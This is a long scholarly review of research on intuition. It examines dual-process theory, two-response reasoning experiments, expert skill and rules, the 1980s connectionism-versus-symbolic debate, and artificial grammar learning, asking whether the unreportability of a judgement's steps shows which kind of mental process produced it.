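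Kahneman and Klein accepted Simon's mechanism, skilled recognition, but thought that intuitive judgements had at least one other source. Some come from heuristics, mental shortcuts that often replace a hard question with an easier one, as when an investor judges whether a share is good value by how much they like the company. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people cannot distinguish these intuitions from skilled ones by how confident they feel, so the person who has an intuition may be unable to tell which kind it is.

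Recognition also doesn't fully explain judgements about new cases. Someone who has never heard or read "She seems sleeping" has no stored verdict to retrieve. They might recognise that the sentence resembles familiar ones, but another process then has to determine which resemblances matter.

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber try to explain what intuitions have in common without assuming that they share a mechanism. On their view, the mind contains many specialised mechanisms for drawing inferences, each suited to a particular subject. We call a conclusion an intuition when it comes to mind with confidence but without the reasons for it. Intuitions are therefore alike in how their conclusions appear to the person. They apply the same idea to explicit argument. To reason, someone has to see that one statement is a good reason for another, and Mercier and Sperber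 think this is also an intuition. A person who can state every step of an argument may still be unable to say what makes each step seem right.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* that the accompanying feeling could be a feeling of reliability. He discusses Paul Boghossian's example of a highly strung man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, finds himself concluding that there is much suffering in the world. The second thought occurs because of the content of the first, but it does not seem to him to follow from it. Shea proposes that the man lacks the feeling of reliability. Psychologists have found comparable feelings in perception, memory and action, where they roughly track how well a process is working and affect what the person does next. A feeling of uncertainty, for instance, makes someone more likely to stop and check.

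Shea's proposal supports Mercier and Sperber on one point. If similar signals accompany seeing, remembering and acting, a shared feeling of confidence is poor evidence of a shared process. The signal roughly indicates how far to trust a result but doesn't describe how the mind reached it.

### Dual-process theory

The best-known attempt to find a single kind of process behind intuitive judgements is dual-process theory, a family of theories that divide thinking into two types. Trafford and Tillas give the standard list of features, in which Type 1 processes are fast, automatic, associative, heuristic and intuitive, while Type 2 processes are rule-based, analytical and reflective. Many writers call these System 1 and System 2, and AI researchers have since borrowed the labels.

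In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people immediately think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. According to the default-interventionist version of the theory, which Kahneman made famous, Type 1 processing produces the 10-cent answer, and Type 2 processing may then correct it.

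In 2013, two leading dual-process theorists, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich, rejected the view that the features on the standard list always occur together. They gave each type of process one defining feature and treated the rest as correlates, which may be present or absent in a given case. A researcher who finds that someone cannot report the steps of a judgement therefore cannot conclude from this alone that the process was also fast, effortless and associative.

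On their definition, Type 1 processes are autonomous. Once the right stimulus appears, they run to completion without needing working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Type 2 processes do need working memory, and people use them to suppose that something is true while keeping the supposition separate from what they believe. Autonomy explains why some intuitions survive correction. In another problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken graduate who cares about social justice, and tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *How You Make Judgments*, a forum post about this research, points out that people who know probability theory can still feel that Linda must be a feminist bank teller.

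Evans and Stanovich counted consciousness among the correlates of the two types of processing, so inaccessibility is at most what this report calls an evidential sign of Type 1 processing. One reason not to make it the defining mark is that people are often conscious of what a Type 1 process produces, such as the "10 cents" that comes to mind. Another is that Type 2 processing includes steps that nobody can report. Multiplying 17 by 6 in one's head takes working memory, but people usually can't report how they got 42 from 7 times 6. Working memory is also a more practical defining mark, because an experimenter can interfere with it and see whether performance suffers, without relying on self-reports.

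This definition makes the theory easier to defend but the category less informative, because it again describes a process by what it lacks, in this case a need for working memory. Stanovich has described the autonomous processes as a *set* of systems that includes emotional responses, innate mechanisms and skills that have become automatic with practice. De Cruz, who thinks intuitions are typical products of Type 1 processing, also notes that several processes work in parallel and can each count as intuitive. Knowing that a judgement was Type 1 would rule out some explanations of it, such as step-by-step calculation with numbers held in mind, without showing which of the many autonomous processes produced it.

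### Two objections

In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued against the two-type scheme in *The Mythical Number Two*. They considered four features that theorists had used to describe mental processes: whether a process is conscious, whether it is intentional, whether the person can control it, and whether it is efficient, meaning that it uses little attention. The scheme assumes that these features go together. Melnikoff and Bargh argued that processes often have some of the features without the others, and that nobody had shown that the features generally go together.

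Skilled typing, for example, has some features of each type. A typist starts deliberately and can stop at will, so typing is intentional and controllable. But it also takes little attention, and most typists cannot say which finger they use for a particular letter without moving their hands or imagining the movement.

Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), including Evans and Stanovich, replied in defence of the theory in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*. They regarded only the rigid typology as a myth. The main defence was already in Evans and Stanovich's earlier distinction between features that define the two types and features that merely correlate with them. If only autonomy and the use of working memory define the types, a process can be both intentional and inaccessible without contradicting the theory.

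I think this defence works for dual-process theory, but it doesn't support treating inaccessibility as a sign of which type of process produced a judgement. A correlate is useful only to the extent that someone has measured the correlation, and Melnikoff and Bargh complained, among other things, that such measurements were lacking. Without them, we don't know how often Type 1 and Type 2 processes are inaccessible, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio.

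In 2011, Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer made a different objection, arguing that intuitive and deliberate judgements both rest on rules and that the same rule can underlie both. One of Gigerenzer's favourite examples is a fielder catching a high ball. The fielder can watch the ball and adjust their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant, without calculating where the ball will land. Many players do this without being able to say what they are doing, but a coach could teach the rule to someone who then follows it on purpose. The rule is the same in both cases, but its steps would be accessible only in the second.

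Defenders can answer that they never distinguished the two types by whether a process uses rules. Evans and Stanovich list "associative" and "rule-based" only as correlates, so a Type 1 process may follow a rule. The two types could still differ in whether the person needs working memory to apply the rule. But anyone who gives this answer can no longer infer that a process is associative because it is intuitive, and that inference was a large part of what the original list seemed to offer.

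A recent experiment adds some evidence for a common process. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked 128 people to choose between options on the basis of uncertain evidence, and instructed them to decide either intuitively or deliberately. The instructions substantially changed how long people took and how consciously they felt they were deciding, yet a single model could account for both kinds of decision. In this model, pieces of evidence and options support or inhibit one another in a network until it settles on a consistent interpretation, which favours one option.

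Two different processes could still have produced the two sets of decisions, even though one model fits both, and a simple choice task may not require much deliberation. Still, the experiment shows that a large difference in conscious experience need not mean a difference in the kind of process. Researchers who agree that there is one process also disagree about what it does. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer would describe it as following a rule, whereas Forst and Glöckner describe it as a network settling into a stable state.

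### The two-response experiments

Default-interventionist theory also predicts that when a tempting answer conflicts with the correct one, people who answer correctly will typically have started with the tempting answer and then corrected it. Evidence that correct answers take longer cannot establish this, because a person might start deliberating immediately and never consider the wrong answer.

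Valerie Thompson and her colleagues had developed a more direct method, in which people give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to answer it. People seldom changed their answers. But some participants might have ignored the instruction and deliberated before answering the first time. Asking them would not have settled whether they had, since people may be poor at telling which of their thoughts came first. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, therefore tried to prevent deliberation before the first answer.

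Their participants solved two sorts of problem. In the base-rate problems, they read, for example, that a study contained clowns and accountants, that Person L was funny, and that there were 5 clowns and 995 accountants. The description suggests a clown, but the numbers make an accountant much more likely. In the syllogisms, they had to say whether a conclusion followed from two premises. "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that does not follow. Each participant received eight problems of each sort. The tempting answer conflicted with the correct one in half of them and agreed with it in the other half.

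There were four experiments, with 419 participants in all:

- In the first, 101 people simply received the instruction to give their first, intuitive answer as quickly as possible.
- In the second, 104 people had three seconds to give the first answer. Bago and De Neys chose this limit because another group had taken a little under three seconds just to read the question and click on an answer.
- In the third, 99 people had to remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid while they gave the first answer. This loads working memory, which Type 2 processing needs.
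- In the fourth, 115 people had both the deadline and the dots, and had to remember the dots during the second answer as well.

Apart from the dots in the fourth experiment, nothing restricted the second answer. Bago and De Neys discarded answers that came too late and trials on which people had forgotten the pattern. The conflict problems gave these results, averaged over the four experiments:

| First answer | Final answer | Base-rate problems | Syllogisms |
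|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Correct | Incorrect | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 56.7% | 48.1% |

The commonest outcome was an incorrect first answer that the person never corrected, just as the default-interventionist theory predicts. But of the trials that ended with a correct answer, 74.8 per cent of the base-rate trials and 87.6 per cent of the syllogism trials had begun with one. Correction did occur, but it accounted for only a minority of the correct final answers. (These are shares of trials, not of people, although individuals were fairly consistent from one problem to the next.)

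With only two options, some first answers would be right by luck. Bago and De Neys reply that guessing would have produced the same accuracy whether or not the answers conflicted. But on problems without conflict, people's first and final answers were both correct about 91 per cent of the time for base-rate problems and 73 per cent for syllogisms.

That reply rules out the possibility that everyone guessed, but not that some people guessed while others followed the stereotype or their beliefs. The reported figures can test this. Someone who always follows the stereotype or their beliefs gets every no-conflict problem right and every conflict problem wrong, while someone who guesses gets about half of each right. In both cases the two percentages add up to 100, as they would for any mixture of such people. For first answers, they added up to 126 on the base-rate problems (33.2 per cent correct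 with conflict and 92.8 per cent without) and about 123 on the syllogisms (45.9 and 77.3). The first answers were therefore also sensitive to something that goes with the correct answer, which guessing and following stereotypes or beliefs can't explain.

Hidden deliberation does not explain the results well either. If people had been deliberating at the first stage, the deadline and the dots should have reduced the share of trials that were correct both times, but none of the restrictions did. For the syllogisms, the share rose from 35.1 per cent with instructions alone to 49.7 per cent with both restrictions. This rise is not good evidence that people reason better under the restrictions, because extra guessing would also push accuracy on these problems up towards 50 per cent, and removing the trials on which people forgot the dots may have left a more able or attentive sample.

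People were highly confident in answers they did not change, whether these were right or wrong. When they changed an answer, they were less confident and took longer at the second stage. Bago and De Neys suggest that several intuitions can arise at once, one from the stereotype or belief and another from the logical structure of the problem, and that the stronger one determines the first answer. In this "hybrid" model, there are still two types of processing, but the first can produce logical answers by itself.

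### Later support and challenges

Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, reported seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem as evidence that correct answers to it can also be intuitive. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys asked what distinguishes people with greater cognitive capacity. On the corrective view, such people should be especially good at overriding their first answers. Capacity did correlate with correction, but only weakly (r = 0.22), and it correlated more strongly with being right the first time (r = 0.44). Perhaps people with greater capacity have practised the relevant principles until applying them became automatic, although a correlation can't show that this is how their intuitions arose.

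Other researchers have used a method without a deadline. They instruct people to answer from belief or stereotype, which makes logic irrelevant to the task, and test whether logic interferes anyway. Simon Handley and colleagues found that people were slower and less accurate at judging whether a conclusion was believable when its believability conflicted with its validity. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm*, a 2025 study, applied this method to base rates, and its results also favour the view that Type 1 processing has access to a problem's logical structure.

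One weakness of the two-response method is that nobody knows how much time pressure or memory load is needed to prevent deliberation. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* acknowledges that there is no established threshold for either. In one of its experiments, people had six seconds to give a first rating while remembering four crosses in a three-by-three grid. The next experiment shortened the deadline to 5.5 seconds and used five crosses in a four-by-four grid, to leave less room for deliberation. A critic can always argue that some deliberation remained. This is less plausible if harsher restrictions don't reduce the number of correct answers, but no single experiment can rule it out.

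A more serious challenge is that the fast process may be responding to superficial cues. In the base-rate problems, someone could choose the right group just by noticing which number was larger, which would hardly be reasoning about probability. In 2022, Omid Ghasemi and colleagues tested a similar possibility for deductive arguments. They included arguments whose conclusions neither followed from the premises nor conflicted with them, some of which looked like valid arguments. This superficial resemblance interfered with judgements of believability as much as real validity did. They concluded that people do draw inferences intuitively, but base them on structural features that usually accompany validity rather than on validity itself.

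The question remains open. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, a 2025 paper on the effects of training in deduction, still treats the two as rival explanations. It lists findings that any account must explain: people give correct answers under pressure, sense a conflict even when they answer wrongly, and respond to the validity of an argument even when asked only to say how likeable or bright it seems. If a matching heuristic explains all this, the fast process uses a cruder procedure than logic but still responds to how the parts of an argument fit together.

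### Logic without a report

Bago and De Neys measured speed and tolerance of memory load, but not whether participants had access to the steps that led to their first answers. People may be able to explain an answer they gave quickly. Beauvais (2024) comes closer to testing whether people have such access. People answered bat-and-ball, base-rate and risky-choice problems both with and without time pressure, and justified their answers with no time limit. A justification counted as correct if it referred to the appropriate logical principle. In two of the three tasks, people were more likely to give a correct justification after reaching a correct answer by deliberation than after reaching one intuitively.

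So at least some people seem to reach the right answer quickly without being able to state the principle behind it. The measure is imperfect, because someone who answered intuitively could work out a good justification afterwards without access to the original steps, and someone who did follow the principle might express it badly.

Carlo Reverberi and colleagues tested unconscious inference more directly in 2012. People saw a conditional premise about numbers, such as "if there is a 3, there is an 8", and then a second premise that appeared too briefly for most of them to notice. They then said whether a further number was odd or even. They were faster when this number was the conclusion of the two premises, even if they had not been aware of the second one. Of the kinds of conditional argument tested, only the simplest produced this effect, so it does not show that people can do every kind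 of logical reasoning without awareness. But it is hard to see how they could have reported an inference from a premise they did not know they had seen.

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum think such findings are evidence about the form of the representations involved. In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), they defend the idea of a language of thought, in which the mind represents things using structures whose separate parts can recombine, somewhat as words do in sentences. They argue that both System 1 and deliberate thought use such structures.

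The syllogisms in Bago and De Neys's experiments help show why structure matters. The premises "All dogs have four legs" and "Puppies are dogs" support the conclusion "Puppies have four legs". If the second premise and the conclusion change places, the argument contains the same words but is no longer valid. Bago and De Neys made their conflict and no-conflict versions by switching sentences in this way. A process that only registered which ideas go together, such as puppies, dogs and legs, could not tell the two arguments apart, so a process that does tell them apart must respond to how the ideas are arranged.

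This doesn't prove that the mind contains a language of thought, because a heuristic that checks whether terms appear in a familiar order would also respond to arrangement. But it is evidence against the assumption that fast, unconscious processes must be associative. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys extends the point beyond logic. After reviewing research on reasoning and on moral and cooperative choices, De Neys finds no solid ground for assigning particular responses exclusively to one type of thinking. Theorists have often assumed that some responses require deliberation, for example that people must deliberate to take account of consequences when an emotional reaction favours a different choice.

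If people often draw inferences they cannot report, then a failure to report any steps is only weak evidence that a conclusion came from association rather than inference. A researcher trying to tell the two apart would learn more by changing the argument, as Ghasemi and colleagues did, so that logic, belief and superficial form no longer all support the same answer.

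## Does inaccessibility show whether rules or a network produced the answer?

Even if people can draw inferences they cannot report, it is still unclear what sort of mechanism draws them. In the 1980s, cognitive scientists disagreed about whether the mind applies stored rules, as a conventional computer program does, or works like a network of simple connected units with no written rules. Some supporters of the network view thought intuition was evidence for it, because experts and native speakers rarely know of any rules behind what they do.

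### Two ways to build a system

The past tense of English verbs shows how the two designs differ. A symbolic program might contain a list of irregular verbs with their past tenses, and a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb not on the list. Given "go", it finds the verb on the list and returns "went". Given "walk", or a made-up verb such as "plim", it adds "-ed". A programmer could point to the line that contains the rule and change it.

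A network has no such line. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes networks of many simple units, each with a numerical level of activity. Connectionism uses such networks to model the mind. Each connection between units has a positive or negative weight, and a unit influences its neighbour by its activity multiplied by that weight. Suppose one unit has an activity of 1 and a connection weight of 0.8, and another has an activity of 0.5 and a connection weight of −0.4. Together they send their shared neighbour 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the neighbour's activity depends on this total. Activity spreads from the input units until the output units settle into a pattern, which is the answer. During training, a learning procedure adjusts the weights to bring the answers closer to the correct ones.

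David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn the sounds of English verbs into the sounds of their past tenses, to explain why young children say "went", then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". On a traditional account, the child has learned the "-ed" rule, which for a time overrides the stored word. On Smolensky's account, the weights that produce "went" are good enough while the child knows only a few verbs, most of them irregular. As the child learns more regular verbs, the connections that produce "-ed" grow strong enough to override the older ones, until further practice corrects the weights. Either design could produce the mistake, and the child could not explain it either way.

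### Experts who cannot state their rules

In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argue that an expert is "simply not following any rules". They describe five stages in learning a skill. A novice driver follows instructions such as shifting into second gear at ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, whose sounds are hard to put into words. A competent driver leaving a motorway works out whether the car is going too fast. A proficient driver feels that it is but still has to decide what to do, while an expert simply slows down. On their view, the expert can tell apart a huge number of situations, perhaps 50,000 types of position for a chess master, and responds to each directly.

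Part of their evidence is that experts have trouble giving rules for what they do. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks the prophet Euthyphro how to recognise piety, and Euthyphro can only give examples. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had similar trouble when he built expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. When he suggested a rule, the specialist would agree and then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't true after all.

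Feigenbaum thought the rules were still being used. People learning to tie their shoes have to think hard about each step, but after enough practice the knowledge is "compiled", as he put it, and no longer needs conscious attention. He was comparing practice to a compiler, which is software that translates a program from a form people can read into instructions a machine can run. The translated program still does the same job, although almost nobody could read it.

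*The Battle of Myths* (Masís 2019) recounts Hubert Dreyfus's answer to this kind of reply. A child may need training wheels to learn to ride a bicycle, but nobody thinks the wheels are still there, invisible, once the child can ride without them. The comparison shows that something can be necessary for learning a skill but play no part in the skill itself. But we can't check whether a rule has gone from an expert's mind the way we can see that training wheels have gone from a bicycle. Dreyfus and Feigenbaum disagree about whether practice removes the rules or compiles them.

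If the expert did state a rule, that would not settle the matter either. According to the Dreyfuses, experts who are pressed for their rules go back to the ones they learned as beginners and no longer use. They could be accurately remembering how they once performed but be wrong about how they perform now.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, are more cautious. They give several reasons to doubt that experts reason unconsciously from a theory of their field, one of which is that experts aren't aware of doing so, but they concede that the idea is "not provably mistaken". They compare it with three alternatives. The first is that trial and error changes the brain in ways that no theory of the field could describe. The second is that experts store tens of thousands of past cases and look for the ones most like the present case. The third, which the Dreyfuses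 favor, is that the rules people learn as beginners affect how later experience changes the brain, but nobody could find those rules in what the expert's brain now does.

Experts are no more aware of changes in their synapses, or of searching through thousands of old cases, than they are of applying rules. On all four views, we would expect experts to have little to say about how they reached a decision, so the likelihood ratio between any two views is close to 1. Lack of awareness is good evidence against the idea that experts consciously work through rules as beginners do, but Feigenbaum did not claim this.

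The Dreyfuses' other reasons bear more directly on how experts think. Experts respond quickly and with little effort, and expert systems had not matched the best human specialists. In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy compare these claims with the evidence, much of it from chess, and point out that Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition also explains the speed. In that account, players learn to link each familiar pattern to an action, as in "if the pawns in front of the king stand like this, consider sacrificing a bishop". Each link has the form of a rule, so a system of rules could be both fast and impossible to report.

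Chess computers have also shown that expert play is possible without human-like intuition. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik by four points to two. Both programs searched through possible moves without the sort of grasp of the whole position that the Dreyfuses attribute to experts. These victories do not show that people play chess in the same way.

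Stuart Dreyfus also ran an experiment in which the international master Julio Kaplan added numbers, read out at about one a second, while playing chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. Gobet and Chassy object that the report omits details needed to assess it, including the difference in strength between the two players. They cite larger, controlled experiments in which players chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied the part of working memory responsible for control. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) reply that the Dreyfuses never said that experts do not search. A master may calculate a sequence of moves and then judge the resulting position intuitively.

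The experiments with a second task provide evidence that no player could have supplied by introspection. They suggest that strong play depends partly on working memory, but they do not show whether the rest of the process uses rules. *Unconscious Intelligence in the Skilled Control of Expert Action*, a 2023 paper, argues that experts can carry out even automatic actions intelligently. If so, an automatic action may still involve thought.

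### Smolensky's two processors

Smolensky begins by using awareness to distinguish the conscious rule interpreter from the intuitive processor. The conscious rule interpreter is the part of the mind that follows explicit instructions one step at a time, as a physics student does with a textbook formula. Knowledge in this form is useful to a culture because many people can have it, they can check one another's conclusions, and beginners can use it before they have any experience. The intuitive processor is responsible for almost all skilled performance, including perception, fluent speech and the hunches of experienced problem solvers.

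Smolensky says that intuitive conclusions by definition do not come from consciously applying rules, and that intuitive processing "need not have the same character" as conscious rule application. This leaves open that the two might have the same character. He does not infer from our unawareness of the second processor's steps that it must work differently.

According to what Smolensky calls the unconscious rule interpretation hypothesis, the intuitive processor also works through rules in sequence, and the symbols in those rules stand for much the same concepts that people use when they think about the task consciously. Native speakers would then be following rules of grammar without knowing it. Smolensky finds the idea appealing but rejects it, and lists three of the reasons connectionists give for doing so. AI systems built this way seemed too brittle and inflexible to model real expertise.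 Writing down expert knowledge as rules seemed impractical in many areas, such as common sense. And the hypothesis had given researchers almost no insight into how the brain represents knowledge.

The second reason comes closest to an appeal to inaccessibility, but it is about whether anyone can write a set of rules that works. Linguists have written detailed rules for languages whose speakers could not state them. If researchers had done the same for common sense, this objection would disappear, even if ordinary people still had no access to the rules. Smolensky also says that he will not use the article to argue against the hypothesis, and he calls the motive for seeking an alternative a "hunch" that would take at least a decade to assess.

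In Smolensky's own proposal, the intuitive processor is the kind of network that Davies later discussed, with each concept spread over many units. Only a description of the individual units and weights can be complete and exact. A rule may roughly describe the network's behaviour, but the network does not use that rule to produce its output. Smolensky also considers a simpler design, in which each unit stands for a word and the connections reflect how strongly the words are associated. He rejects it because spreading activation between associated words could not handle complex tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. So even if we knew that a network had rejected "She seems sleeping", we could not conclude that it had done so by association.

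Smolensky does have an explanation of why awareness fades with practice. A network that can process language could store a rule in words, as a pattern of activity. When the situation matches the rule's condition, that part of the pattern brings back the rest, and the system carries out the instruction. This takes time, and the pattern has to remain stable throughout. Practice gradually builds weights that lead straight from the input to the correct output, until the answer arrives before the system has recalled the rule. Smolensky suggests that only large patterns of activity that last a relatively long time can enter consciousness. The direct route produces no such pattern, so the expert is not aware of it.

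This explanation of the loss of awareness assumes that the mind is a network. Feigenbaum's compiled rules would explain the loss too, so it doesn't favour either view. According to Smolensky, the beginner's conscious rule-following also takes place in the network. If he is right, even a person who could report every step of a calculation might be using a network to carry it out.

In a commentary published with Smolensky's article, the computer scientist Michael Dyer, who liked networks, doubted that simple association could explain some quick answers. If you tell a Finnish friend that all Finns are terrible at music, the friend will probably reply, "What about Sibelius?" Dyer pointed out that association alone would tend to bring to mind Finns who *are* terrible at music. To find a counterexample, the friend has to search for someone who belongs to the group but lacks the property. Even if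 the friend says the name just came to mind, the content of the reply gives us a reason to think that the process did more than associate.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on intuition and explicit rules

Also in 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* defended the view, which they called Classical, that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. Their main argument was that mental abilities come in related groups. People who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store". We should expect this if thoughts have parts and mental processes respond to how those parts are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network with only one of two related abilities would be just as easy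 to build as a network with both, so connectionists had to explain why human minds do not have such gaps.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that several connectionists had already tried to build networks with structured representations. Whoever is right, the argument is about which abilities people have, so it would be no stronger or weaker if people could report all their mental processes.

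Fodor and Pylyshyn also list reasons why so many people found networks attractive. One is that conventional models had made little progress with "nonverbal or intuitive" processes. We know how to ride a bicycle and what our close friends look like, but would have great difficulty putting either into words. According to the argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn report, we must therefore store this knowledge in a form unlike language, whereas conventional computers operate on language-like expressions. This inference from inaccessibility to a kind of machinery is weak, because the knowledge might well have a sentence-like form even if the systems that produce speech have no access to it.

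Fodor and Pylyshyn reply to the whole list together, saying that each argument has one of two defects. Some are objections to features that symbolic systems do not need to have, such as explicit rules and all-or-nothing responses. Others, such as the arguments about speed and resistance to damage, concern how engineers build present-day computers, and a brain might run the same symbolic processes in another way. But Fodor and Pylyshyn do not say which defect the argument from intuition has, and they never return to it. Chater and Oaksford remarked that Fodor and Pylyshyn do not address nonverbal and intuitive processing, but they also left the subject aside.

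However, Fodor and Pylyshyn's discussion of explicit rules mostly answers the question. A symbolic machine must explicitly represent the things it operates on, which for a program that analyses sentences are descriptions of how the words fit together. The program's rules may be stored as text that the machine reads, but engineers can also wire them into the hardware. A pocket calculator, for example, adds by a fixed procedure but contains no statement of that procedure that it could display. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the absence of explicit rules in a process cannot refute the Classical view. Chater and Oaksford, who disagree with them about a great deal, agree that this issue does not decide between the two designs.

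Someone who concludes from inaccessibility that a network produced the answer therefore needs two further steps. The first is to infer that a person's mind contains no explicit rule because the person cannot state one. Searle would have accepted this step, since he denied that there could be unconscious mental rules, but his reasons concerned what makes a state mental. The second is to infer that there is no symbolic processing because there are no explicit rules, and the calculator shows that this step fails.

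Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the opposite discovery, that a process uses explicit rules, would be more informative. It would count against connectionism, because they believed that networks could not store and apply rules. Smolensky directly challenged that belief by describing how a network might recall a rule and act on it, though he admitted that nobody could yet build such a network.

The two sides also disagreed about what can be learned from speed. A neuron takes tens of milliseconds to fire, so a task that people finish in under a second seems to leave time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this showed only that the brain does not run its programs as an electronic computer does. Chater and Oaksford answered that such a limit still rules out many methods, even if the true number of steps is much larger than a hundred. One way to add two numbers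 is to repeatedly move 1 from the second to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million this way would take a million steps, yet most people can do the sum in less than a second. Their speed shows that they did not use this method, even if they have no idea how they got the answer.

### Learning an artificial grammar

It is hard to discover what native speakers or chess masters have learned, because nobody has a record of everything they have seen or heard. Psychologists have therefore taught people small artificial languages in the laboratory. The "sentences" are strings of letters, and a set of rules known as a finite-state grammar determines which strings are allowed. In this invented example, A, B and C are places on a route, and each move adds a letter:

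- From the start, write T and go to A, or write V and go to B.
- At A, write P and stay there, or write X and go to C.
- At B, write X and stay there, or write S and go to C.
- At C, write V or S and stop.

The grammar allows TXV, TPXS, TPPXV, VSV, VXSS and VXXSV, among many others. It does not allow TPSXV, because S is not an option at A.

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings generated by a grammar, without telling them that there were any rules. He then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to decide which new strings followed the same rules. They were right about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but they could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously abstracted the structure of the grammar.

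Dreyfus and Feigenbaum's disagreement arises here as well, because people may be unable to state the rules for the simple reason that they never learned them. Other kinds of knowledge would also lead to fairly good judgements. People might have learned which letters tend to occur next to each other, or they might compare each new string with the ones they remember. In an experiment of this kind, unlike in the case of chess, the researcher can choose new strings for which these explanations make different predictions. Suppose that someone has studied the six strings above and then sees three new ones:

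| New string | Does it follow the grammar? | Are all its pairs of adjacent letters familiar? | Is it one letter away from a studied string? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPPPPXS | Yes | Yes | No |
| TPXSV | No | Yes | Yes, from TPXS |
| TPSXV | No | No | Yes, from TPPXV |

A person who had learned the grammar would accept only TPPPPXS. A person who relied on familiar pairs would accept both TPPPPXS and TPXSV, and one who looked for similarity to remembered strings would accept TPXSV and TPSXV but not TPPPPXS. Real judgements are less clear-cut, so experimenters compare how often people accept each type of string. But all three people might say only that some strings looked right and others didn't.

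Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau tested the first alternative in 1990. One group studied whole strings, and another saw only the pairs of letters in them. The second group then judged new strings almost as well as the first, although a list of pairs does not show, for example, which letter can start a string. In another experiment, people rejected strings containing a forbidden pair much more easily than strings with permitted pairs in the wrong places. People who had studied whole strings could also recognise many of the pairs in them. Perruchet and Pacteau concluded that people were using conscious knowledge of fragments. If so, participants in such experiments were aware of the knowledge they used, even though they were unaware of the rules.

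John Vokey and Lee Brooks tested the second alternative in 1992 by varying grammaticality and similarity separately. Some grammatical strings differed by one letter from a string that people had studied, while others were further from all the studied strings. They divided the ungrammatical strings in the same way. People were more likely to accept a string if it was grammatical, but also if it was close to a studied string, which suggested that memory for whole examples played a part. However, a string close to a studied one usually shares many fragments with it. Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire later matched close and distant strings for shared fragments, and found that closeness to a whole studied string then made little difference.

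Knowlton and Squire had also found that people with amnesia classified new strings about as well as healthy people did but were much worse at recognising the strings they had studied. This result is evidence that people do not judge new strings by consciously recalling old ones. But memories of the old strings might still influence a judgement when the person cannot recall them, so the result does not rule out comparison with stored examples. Knowlton and Squire needed the balanced strings to test for such comparison.

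How much people rely on fragments may depend on how many examples they have seen. In 1997 Thierry Meulemans and Martial Van der Linden reported that people who had studied 32 strings judged new ones mainly by familiar fragments, while people who had studied 125 were sensitive to the grammar itself. Theresa Johnstone and David Shanks objected that the grammatical and ungrammatical test strings also differed in where their fragments occurred, so people could have told them apart by knowing which fragments belong at which positions, without knowing the grammar. To answer this objection, researchers would need test strings that don't differ in this way.

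Networks can also learn these grammars. In 1989 Axel Cleeremans, David Servan-Schreiber and McClelland trained a recurrent network, which feeds its own previous internal state back in along with each new letter, to predict the next letter of strings from a grammar of Reber's. After 60,000 training strings, the network could separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings perfectly. In a version with very few internal units, the internal states fell into groups that corresponded to the places in the grammar, like A, B and C in the example above. Nobody had given the network the rules, yet it had come to keep track of the same distinctions as the rules do. (Later researchers have found whole algorithms inside trained networks.)

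Participants in the human experiments see far fewer examples, so this does not show that they learn in the same way. In 1992 Zoltan Dienes made a closer comparison by testing how well several models predicted which strings people found easy or hard to classify. Only networks of one type passed all his tests, but Dienes noted that these could be regarded as abstracting an incomplete set of the grammar's rules. "Rules" and "network" are therefore not always competing answers, because a rule may describe what a system built from weights has learned to do.

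The strongest evidence for abstract rules seemed to come from experiments that changed the letters. Reber found in 1969 that people who had memorised strings from one grammar found it easier to memorise new strings from the same grammar, even when the new strings used entirely different letters. Knowledge of particular pairs of letters could not have helped them. But Brooks and Vokey pointed out that a new string can resemble an old one in its pattern of repetitions. MXVVVM and BDCCCB have no letters in common, but each begins and ends with the same letter and has three identical letters in a row. They found that such resemblances explained part of the advantage people kept when the letters changed. Dienes and others later built a network that could also transfer what it had learned to a new set of letters.

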